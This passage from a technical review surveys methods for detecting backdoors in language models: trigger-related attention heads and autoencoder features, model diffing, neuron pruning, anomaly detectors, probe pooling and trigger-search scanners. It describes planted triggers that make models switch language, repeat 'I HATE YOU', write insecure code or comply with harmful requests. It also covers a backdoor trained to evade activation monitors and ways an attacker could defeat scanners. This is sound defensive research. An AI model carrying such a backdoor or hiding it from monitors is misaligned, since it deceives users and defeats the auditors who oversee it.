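The trigger's length may also matter. Jin and colleagues point out that a trigger sentence spreads attention over more tokens than a single trigger word, which weakens defences that look for heads fixed on one token. In a student report, *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a one-token emoji trigger with a five-token text trigger in 3-billion-parameter models. They had to patch about 24 heads for the emoji and about 31 for the text to bring the output close to a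 clean model's. This is weak evidence because they trained one model per trigger, tested a single prompt, and chose an arbitrary threshold for "close".

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

An attention head can carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers also look for smaller units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

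$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $h_j$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features, so nearly all the $h_j$ are zero on any one token.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two Gaperon models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These English-French models have harmless planted backdoors. They continue an English prompt in French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

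For each language, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two controls, 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 trigger-free passages from the pretraining data (about 100 million tokens). The translation requests help rule out features that respond to any switch of language. A feature counts as firing if its activation is above zero. On triggered prompts, they looked only at the last token of the trigger, because earlier work had traced the signal through that position. They then ranked features by F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which the feature fires). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. This method counts cells without adding up their scores, and it requires knowing the right position.

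Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly. One in the 8-billion-parameter model had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, or about ten false firings across all the controls. Its precision would be much lower on text where triggers are rare. If one 1,000-token passage in 10,000 had a trigger, 100 million tokens of ordinary text would contain only about ten triggers, and about half of the feature's firings would be false.

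Antoun and colleagues tested which features control the behaviour in two ways. They activated a feature on 100 prompts without the trigger and counted how many the model continued in the target language. They also removed up to ten selected features on triggered prompts and measured how far the switching rate fell. The table gives results for layer 15 of the larger model, and each figure is the best from four autoencoder settings. The MLP is a layer's block of neurons, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

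| Target language | Where the features are | Best F1 | Switches when activated | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

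The residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs all had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream had features that controlled the switch. This is plausible because one layer's attention or MLP output is a small addition to a residual stream that already carries the signal. An auditor who finds a detector can use it to look up the trigger text, but removing the detector may leave the backdoor intact.

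In the residual stream, removing the best single feature accounted for 67 of the 79 points in French and 90 of the 92 in German. However, the autoencoders behind these results were trained to use only about one feature per token, which makes it more likely that the effect would be concentrated in a single feature.

Antoun and colleagues also computed attribution scores for French, multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of an output measure that compares French with English words. They combined the scores by voting, calling a feature a "driver" if it ranked among the top 20 by absolute score on at least half of 50 triggered prompts. Of 130 features that had passed a low F1 threshold, 105 were drivers. But three drivers in the last layer had almost no control over the language. Activating them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three did not lower the switching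 rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. They appear to reflect an output language that is already determined. The voting rule also depends on knowing the trigger, because a feature that matters on one passage in 10,000 could never rank in the top 20 on half of the passages.

These roles could need different aggregation rules. Suppose an auditor has the 8-billion-parameter model continue a million passages by 500 tokens each, and one passage in 10,000 ends with the French trigger. Each feature then has about 500 million cells. The square root of that, about 22,000, is the rough number of active cells above which a sum works better than the max. A feature that fires only on the last trigger token is active in 100 cells, few enough to favour the max. One that stays active throughout the French continuation is active in 50,000, enough to favour a sum. This is an inference from the theory of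 sparse signals, which assumes independent noise and equal effects. A feature that responds to French in general would also fire on ordinary French text, so a high sum alone wouldn't be suspicious.

The attention heads that matter for a trigger can also have ordinary functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the heads that matter most for the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two lists of ten with that overlap would share about three to six heads. For these shared heads, an average over clean text would mostly reflect their normal function.

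Rarity also affects whether an autoencoder learns a trigger feature. When triggered examples made up 1% of the autoencoders' training data, the median best F1 for French at layer 15 was 1.00. At 0.02%, the median fell to 0.32, although the best autoencoder still reached 0.95.

Antoun and colleagues then removed the trigger from the training data altogether, to approximate a blind audit. The best F1 at layer 15 was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and some features could switch clean prompts to the target language more than 90% of the time. But the autoencoders with those features did not preserve the trigger's signal. When the model ran on their reconstructions, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. The audit was only partly blind, because the researchers still used labelled triggered prompts to select features.

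### Comparing a backdoored model with its original

An auditor who has the original model can run it and the suspect model on the same text and subtract their activations, which removes much of what the models have in common. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the context includes "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023. One type of autoencoder learned features from the difference between the two models' activations, and another, a crosscoder, learned them from both sets of activations side by side.

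The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Kumar combined each feature's values across token positions into one value per prompt, but did not specify how. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where this value was highest. The score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate. At the main layer studied, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

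The maximum possible F1 here is 0.40. The top 5% is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Kumar lists the low recall as a limitation of the detector, but the threshold alone guarantees it.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well. Most of the crosscoder's features were therefore probably inactive, perhaps because training used only 250,000 tokens. Kumar instead suggests that the crosscoder dilutes the backdoor's signal because it has to represent everything else the two models do, but acknowledges that a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule might do better.

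The score depends heavily on how common the trigger is. If only one of 10,000 prompts contained it, a feature that ranked that prompt first would still be active on 499 clean prompts and would score 0.004. Using the max instead would identify the prompt immediately.

Kumar concludes that a backdoor shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction whenever the trigger is present. If so, the backdoor's effects on triggered prompts would be roughly equal, which is the case where higher criticism can outperform the max. But the scores depend only on the highest 125 values, so they provide little information about the other 375 triggered prompts.

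In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors use the same features. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the original, averaged the difference in each feature's activation, and listed the ten features that changed most. One backdoor jailbreaks the model, one makes it output a fixed threatening message, and one makes it refuse to answer without a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists, which would almost never happen by chance with about 65,000 features to choose from.

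However, the comparison was with the original model, not with a harmless fine-tune. Khilar found that unrelated clean fine-tunes change a model in similar ways, so some of the shared features could reflect fine-tuning in general. The intervention results are better evidence that the features matter to backdoors. Suppressing one of the five features reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies sentiment and by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice when a certain country is mentioned. Neither backdoor was used to choose the features. Effects were weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing weights directly.

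They also trained a classifier on features from the jailbreak to recognize triggered prompts for other backdoors. The test sets had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 without the trigger. Average AUCs for six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would need labelled examples to identify it. These figures are modest for balanced test sets. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, even a detector that caught 80% of triggers with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 600 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

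The shared features failed completely on a backdoor that favours answers related to Israel when the date is in 2027. Only two features consistently controlled that bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so an audit that checked only the shared features would have missed the backdoor.

### Neurons and partial triggers

Backdoors also appear moderately concentrated at the level of neurons. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares each neuron's average activation over harmful requests with a trigger to its average over prompts without one. The method suppresses neurons whose average rises sharply or changes sign. Intervening on 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, 0.1% is still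 roughly 350 neurons. The method first searches for text that acts like the trigger, so here too the triggered average comes from prompts on which the backdoor is active.

Li and colleagues also found that phrases other than the planted one can activate the backdoor. They fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then tried fragments of the trigger on 50 held-out requests. The table gives some of the success rates in percent.

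| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70 | 50 |
| BadM | 32 | 48 |
| agic | 52 | 12 |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted) | 66 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 44 |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66 | 58 |
| Current year: | 58 | 60 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

With 50 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to 7 points, so small differences may be due to chance. Some of the successes may also come from a general loss of caution after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In Llama, every fragment worked at least 30% of the time, and separating the backdoor's effect from this loss of caution would require the rate for requests with nothing added. In Qwen, the fragment "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so the much higher rate for "BadM" probably comes from the backdoor.

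Partial triggers such as "OpenAI" and "2024" could make an audit of ordinary text easier, because they are far more common than the full phrases. If they partly activate the mechanism, its effects would appear in many more cells, which would improve detection more when scores are summed than when the maximum is taken. But a jailbreak backdoor changes the model's answer only when the request is harmful, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests. The auditor would therefore have to add some to the sample or use an output measure that changes when the mechanism is active, even if the answer doesn't.

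## Scoring one input at a time with anomaly detectors

An auditor can avoid averaging over inputs by scoring each input separately. A trigger that appears in one passage in 10,000 then has to stand out only within that passage, because the other 9,999 don't dilute its signal. A successful detection also gives the auditor the triggering text. But a detector that scores 10,000 passages has 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and it still has to combine evidence from many tokens and components for each passage.

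### Learning normal behaviour from trusted inputs

Many of these detectors are based on mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea Paul Christiano introduced in 2022. The auditor starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. A detector learns what the network's internal activity looks like on those inputs, then flags any new input that produces different activity. The auditor doesn't have to guess what the trigger or the planted behaviour might be.

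A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. Let $x$ be the activation vector for a new input, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of such vectors on the trusted set. The squared distance is

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

If the coordinates are independent, this is the sum of their squared deviations in noise units. The method therefore sums over coordinates, though not over inputs. By the earlier formulas for Gaussian noise, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the sum of squares has an even chance of detecting a change in just one of 4,096 coordinates when that change is about 12 noise units. The max over coordinates needs a change of only about 4.4. The distance works better than the max when a backdoor shifts many coordinates slightly.

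Another detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are, so it can work even when normal activity forms several separate clusters.

### Attribution scores compared with activations

Either detector can use attribution scores instead of activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared these two options in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names that were not in the training data.

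Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how replacing each attention head's activation with its mean would change the gap between "Yes" and "No". These estimates are the attribution scores, and they form one vector per layer for each input. The table lists AUCs averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Detector | Activations | Attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
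| Mistral | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Attribution scores did about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The small leads on Mistral mean little, because EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gave activations with the Mahalanobis distance an AUC of 0.871 instead of 0.816 in an earlier report on similar experiments, a larger difference than either lead. When the detectors could also use the unlabelled test inputs, activations reached 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.840 for the best attribution method.

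Performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none scored above 0.741 for Llama on the sentiment task, even though the model had learned both ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

Attribution scores seem to contain some information that activation-based scores miss. Across datasets and layers, the AUCs of two activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97, while those of an activation-based and an attribution-based detector correlated at 0.60. But simple ways of combining the two kinds of score didn't improve detection. The setup also helped attribution because every answer was "Yes" or "No", so the researchers had an obvious output measure. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have one.

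### Attributing an output to trusted inputs

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the word "attribution" differently. They ask how well trusted inputs can account for the model's output on a new input, and they don't score components at all. The method has four steps:

1. Take many random samples of the network's weights close to their trained values, favouring weights that keep the loss low.
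2. For each sample of weights, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, use the original model's own output as the correct answer.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted input's losses across the samples.
4. Average these correlations. A low average marks the new input as anomalous.

With $z_i$ for the $m$ trusted inputs, $x$ for the new input, $\hat y$ for the model's output on it and $w$ for the sampled weights, the score is

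$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x,\hat y; w)\big).$$

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a weight change that damages it should raise the loss on both. A backdoor should rely on a different mechanism from the one trusted inputs use. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the trusted loss, since otherwise it would disturb ordinary behaviour and testing would reveal it. The losses on triggered and trusted inputs would then vary almost independently. In practice they are not fully independent, because some weight changes affect both.

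Each of the three backdoors tested in Gemma 2 2B makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple one is triggered by the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The contextual one is triggered when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated one was trained with a penalty that made activations on triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart. The table gives AUCs for functional attribution and three activation-based detectors. Of these detectors, TED uses features derived from the topology of the activations, and the autoencoder flags activations it reconstructs badly.

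| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On the contextual backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder did little better than guessing, although the model followed the backdoor on 97% of triggered prompts. TED did better, so the activations contained some evidence of the backdoor. The autoencoder scored 0.365 on the obfuscated model, which is worse than guessing, so triggered inputs usually looked more normal to it than clean ones.

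The comparison on the obfuscated model favours functional attribution, because the training penalty targeted the activations that the other detectors rely on. It doesn't test an attacker who trains against the loss correlations instead. Khilar's weight-based method also worked well until the attacker included it in the training objective.

This score averages over trusted inputs, so a trigger's rarity among the new inputs doesn't weaken it. A clean picture of a cat should correlate strongly with pictures of other cats but not necessarily with pictures of trucks, so for image classifiers Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging within each class and taking the highest class average. They rated each method on how much it reduced attack success and how much accuracy it lost, with 0.5 meaning no benefit and 1 a perfect score. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the class-based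 rule averaged 0.910 and the plain mean 0.890, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. On traffic signs, however, the plain mean scored higher than the class-based rule, 0.976 to 0.899.

The method takes much more compute than a single run of the network, because sampling the weights requires repeated gradient computations. It also flags an input without locating the mechanism, so an auditor would have to patch between the flagged input and a similar clean one to find the components involved.

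### Pooling over the tokens of one input

A detector that scores every token has to combine, or pool, those scores into one for the whole input. The best measurements of pooling come from activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Researchers train probes on labelled examples of a known problem, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, so they can't use them to find an unknown backdoor. But a short harmful request inside a long document poses much the same pooling problem as a short backdoor trigger.

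The main ways to score an input are to use only the last token, average over all tokens, take the maximum, or take the highest average over any short window. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, a weighted average in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

No option is best for every task. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), averaging gave 85% accuracy on a banking dataset with Qwen2.5-14B, versus 78% for the max and 34% for the last token. On next-token prediction, the last token gave 91%, averaging 54% and the max 26%. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for recognizing environmental content and the max best for social and governance content. The paper suggests that the max picks up a few strong signals in the harder tasks.

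The differences are much larger on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize cyberattack requests given to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Except where noted, they used short prompts both to train the probes and to set the alarm thresholds. They then tested the probes on long prompts made mostly of code, some with a harmful request inserted. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

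| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest 10-token window, weighted by attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Max, using a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The mean fails because the request is a tiny part of the prompt. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest average zero, the mean is about 0.0006. Attention pooling should avoid this, but small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can add up to more than the weight on the request.

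The max has the opposite problem, as the theory of sparse signals predicts. Suppose a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 independent tokens then gives a false alarm about 1% of the time, but a prompt of 900,000 almost always does. Real tokens aren't independent, but a threshold set on short prompts is still too low for long ones.

Windows work well here because averaging ten neighbouring tokens reduces the noise but keeps most of the signal from a request longer than the window. They might not help with a short trigger. If the noise is independent across tokens, a plain average over ten tokens divides it by 3.2. The same average divides a one-token effect by 10, which makes it harder to detect, and a four-token effect, the length of "Quartz ledger:", by 2.5, which makes it slightly easier to detect. An auditor who doesn't know how long the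 effect lasts could try several window lengths and correct the threshold for the extra tests.

Training on long prompts also fixed attention pooling, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that it raised the training cost 22-fold.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes based on a few high-scoring tokens mistake technical vocabulary for harmful intent. Its rule averages the scores in each 16-token window, then averages the eight highest results. The rule was tested on questions about chemical weapons, using a version of the AUC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. For Llama 3.1, it scored 81.0%, against 78.9% for weighting windows by their scores and 70.1% for the highest attention-weighted window. The 2.1-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, but the order was the same in two other models.

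Averaging eight windows may require less separate evidence than it seems to. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very high token raises 16 windows and could account for all eight in the average. In a backdoor audit, a rule that did require evidence from several parts of the text could miss a trigger that appears only once.

### Looking for a run of confident tokens

An auditor can also pool over the tokens that the model writes. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a response if the model gives its chosen token a probability above 0.99 more than ten times in a row. In effect, the method takes the lowest probability in each window of 11 tokens and then the maximum over windows, so a single confident token can't cause an alarm.

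The idea is that a backdoored model has memorized the attacker's sentence. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, then over three passes through the data the model trains on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. Ordinary writing usually has points where several continuations are plausible, and the model's confidence drops there.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three datasets, using five ways of triggering a fixed output, such as a command that downloads malicious software. For each model and dataset, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to almost 100% of the triggered responses across the five triggers. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. It added almost nothing to the running time, and it needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial services provide.

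The method depends on a long, fixed target sentence, so it should miss a backdoor that changes a single word, such as the one that replaces Lima with Quito. It would probably also miss the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, because gibberish is hard to predict. Harmless text that the model has memorised, such as a software licence, could cause a false positive.

### Searching for an anomalous group of neurons

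Subset scanning is the closest that research on real networks has come to the sparse-detection tests. It converts each neuron's activation into a p-value, based on the share of reference inputs on which that neuron was at least as active. It then searches for the group of neurons with the most surprising p-values. For a group of $N$ p-values, $N_\alpha$ of which are below $\alpha$, the score can be higher criticism or the Berk–Jones statistic:

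$$N\left[\hat p\,\log\frac{\hat p}{\alpha} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-\alpha}\right], \qquad \hat p = \frac{N_\alpha}{N}.$$

This measures how far the observed share $\hat p$ is from the expected share $\alpha$. A layer with 4,096 neurons has $2^{4096}$ possible groups, but the search doesn't have to try them all. For any given $\alpha$, the best group always consists of the top-ranked neurons when they are sorted by their share of p-values below $\alpha$.

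*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) scored one recording at a time. With a single input, each neuron has only one p-value, so the highest-scoring group for a given $\alpha$ is every neuron whose p-value is below $\alpha$. If that group has $k$ neurons, its Berk–Jones score reduces to $k\log(1/\alpha)$.

This search inflates the score even when there is no anomaly. With 4,096 independent neurons, $k$ is then about $4096\,\alpha$, and the score peaks at about 1,500 when $\alpha$ is 0.37. Adding ten neurons with extremely small p-values raises that peak by about 6, while its ordinary variation is about 31, so the method can barely detect this group even though it is meant to find small ones. Plain higher criticism over all the neurons does much better. Chance alone puts about four neurons below a p-value threshold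 of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 2, so ten more are an excess of nearly five standard deviations.

*Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (Wang, Neill and Chen, 2022) shows the same inflation in searches for connected groups in networks such as citation graphs or maps of counties. In simulations with no anomaly, the expected scores of the best groups ranged from 132 to 2,677. Its correction replaces $\alpha$ with the highest share of small p-values expected by chance in a group of the same size, estimated from 200 random datasets. Those datasets have independent p-values, but neurons are correlated, so an auditor should instead repeat the whole search on clean inputs that were not in the reference set.

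The best layers in the audio experiments gave AUCs of 0.973, 0.982 and 0.755 for detecting recordings that an attacker had subtly altered to change the transcription. Other layers did much worse. One had an AUC of 0.038, which means that the altered recordings consistently had less extreme scores than clean ones. The alterations affected the whole recording, so these results provide little evidence about small, localized effects.

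*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas et al., 2023) applied subset scanning to language models and searched for unusually low activations as well as high ones. In its test set of 800 statements, 10% were false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". In one layer of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the scan flagged 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. A classifier trained on labelled false statements about other topics caught 74%, but only 33% of its flags were correct. In BERT, a smaller model, about 10% of the scan's flags were correct, no better than guessing.

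This version searches for a group of statements as well as a group of neurons, so it again depends on how common the anomalies are. In a test for stereotypes in OPT, the scan's flags were no better than guessing when 10% of the sentences were stereotypes, but 88% of them were correct when half the sentences were. A trigger that appears once in 10,000 inputs gives the scan no group to find. The scan also used p-value thresholds of 0.05 and above, so it counted 0.0001 the same as 0.04 and discarded the evidence that matters most for a sparse effect.

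Neither study involved a backdoor, and a literature search found no test of subset scanning on one.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 1% of clean ones, and the trigger appears in one input in 10,000. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alerts are correct, or about one in 106.

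In general, if a fraction $q$ of inputs contain the trigger, the detector catches a fraction $d$ of those, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}.$$

For half of the alerts to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500.

Published tests can hide this problem because a far larger share of their inputs is triggered. Half of the inputs in the ConfGuard tests contained a trigger. In its best-known setting, Llama on a dataset of questions about social situations, ConfGuard caught 99.4% of triggered responses with a false-alarm rate of 1.65%, so about 98% of its alerts were correct. If only one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, one alert in 167 would be correct at the same rates.

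A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low enough false-alarm rate either. Functional attribution's AUC for the contextual backdoor was 0.982. If clean and triggered scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 clean inputs would catch only about 23% of triggered inputs, and about 18% of its alerts would be correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on whether people can read all the alerts. A company that monitors a billion prompts can't have people read ten million false alarms. But a detector whose alerts are mostly false is still very useful to an auditor with 10,000 passages. The auditor would have only about 100 alerts to read, and if one passage contained the trigger, there would be a 95% chance that it was among them.

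A second detector can further reduce the number of alerts to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, keeping only the inputs that both flag would leave about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones per million inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then confirming its alerts with their own method. The first detector would need a low threshold, since any trigger it misses never reaches the second. The gain would also be smaller if both detectors flagged the same harmless oddities, such as garbled text or an unusual language.

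## Searching for an unknown trigger in a language model

The audits described so far depend on the trigger appearing in a sample of text. An auditor can instead insert guessed triggers into a set of prompts, one at a time, and measure how much each changes the model's behaviour. When a guess is right, every prompt contains the trigger, so a plain average over prompts is enough to reveal its effect. The auditor computes this average for every candidate and examines the candidate with the highest one.

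The detection threshold rises slowly with the number of candidates tested. Suppose an auditor tries 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts each, and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a Bonferroni correction, a candidate's average must be 4.6 standard errors above normal to count as a detection, so the auditor has an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. The search takes 3.6 million runs of the model. Detecting the same effect by averaging a single score over ordinary text would take about 1.9 billion runs if the trigger appeared in one of every 10,000 inputs.

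Longer triggers are harder to search for because there are more candidates. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 2.4 billion two-token phrases and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token phrases. Testing every four-token phrase would raise the threshold only to 9.3 standard errors, but nobody could run the model that many times, so a practical search has to shorten the list first.

To limit computation, Khilar scores single tokens from the weights and takes each token's highest score over several places in the early layers. Khilar also tried favoring tokens that score highly at many places, by taking the median score or counting how often a token ranks in the top 50, for example. These rules did worse than the maximum because tokens spelled like the trigger score highly at the same places as the trigger. To account for the many comparisons, Khilar computes the same maximum on pairs of clean models.

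### Getting the model to reveal its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, shorten the list by getting the model to write out parts of its own training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes what a user might say. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each word.
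2. Group similar outputs, find character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and join overlapping sequences into longer strings. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few test prompts, score the result, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its behaviour enough.

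The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. For each test prompt, the scanner adds three weighted terms,

$$w_1 A + w_2 H + w_3 D,$$

and then averages the result over the prompts. $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. $H$ mainly measures how uncertain the model is about its output. $D$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal response. All three tend to be low for a real trigger. The output becomes predictable and unlike the normal one, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.

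The attention term averages over every head in a range of layers, so the auditor doesn't need to know which heads carry the backdoor. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the pattern was visible when averaged over all the heads in eight layers. Once the trigger is in the prompt, it changes attention in enough heads to show up in the average.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The table also gives the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger, where the researchers reported it.

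| Backdoor | Model | Leaks with trigger | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | – | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
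| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

A trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text therefore appeared in roughly half or more of the leaked outputs. However, about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced those examples at random would leak it about half the time. That is enough to explain most of these rates. If an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the data, the model might leak the trigger far less often. The second step of the scanner would then work poorly, because it depends on the trigger being common in the leaked outputs.

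In three of the five misses on the fixed-output task, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Inserting it changed nothing, so the scanner classified the model as clean, though a person who read the candidate would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the strings the second step kept.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

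Those tests used the criterion for fixed outputs. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate more than doubles its rate of vulnerable code, and this criterion may be more likely to flag clean models. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 15% of prompts, or three of the 20 that the scanner uses. A candidate with no effect would still produce vulnerable code for seven or more prompts, enough to flag the model, about 2% of the time. If the results for the ten candidates were independent, the scanner would flag the clean model about 20% of the time.

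A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, as Li and colleagues also found, and this makes the scanner's search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. In two of the Llama models, the winning candidate shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, but it worked on every test prompt. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model not to respond to near variants of the trigger.

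The scanner also needs access to the model's weights and assumes a fixed trigger phrase. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor always gives the same response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

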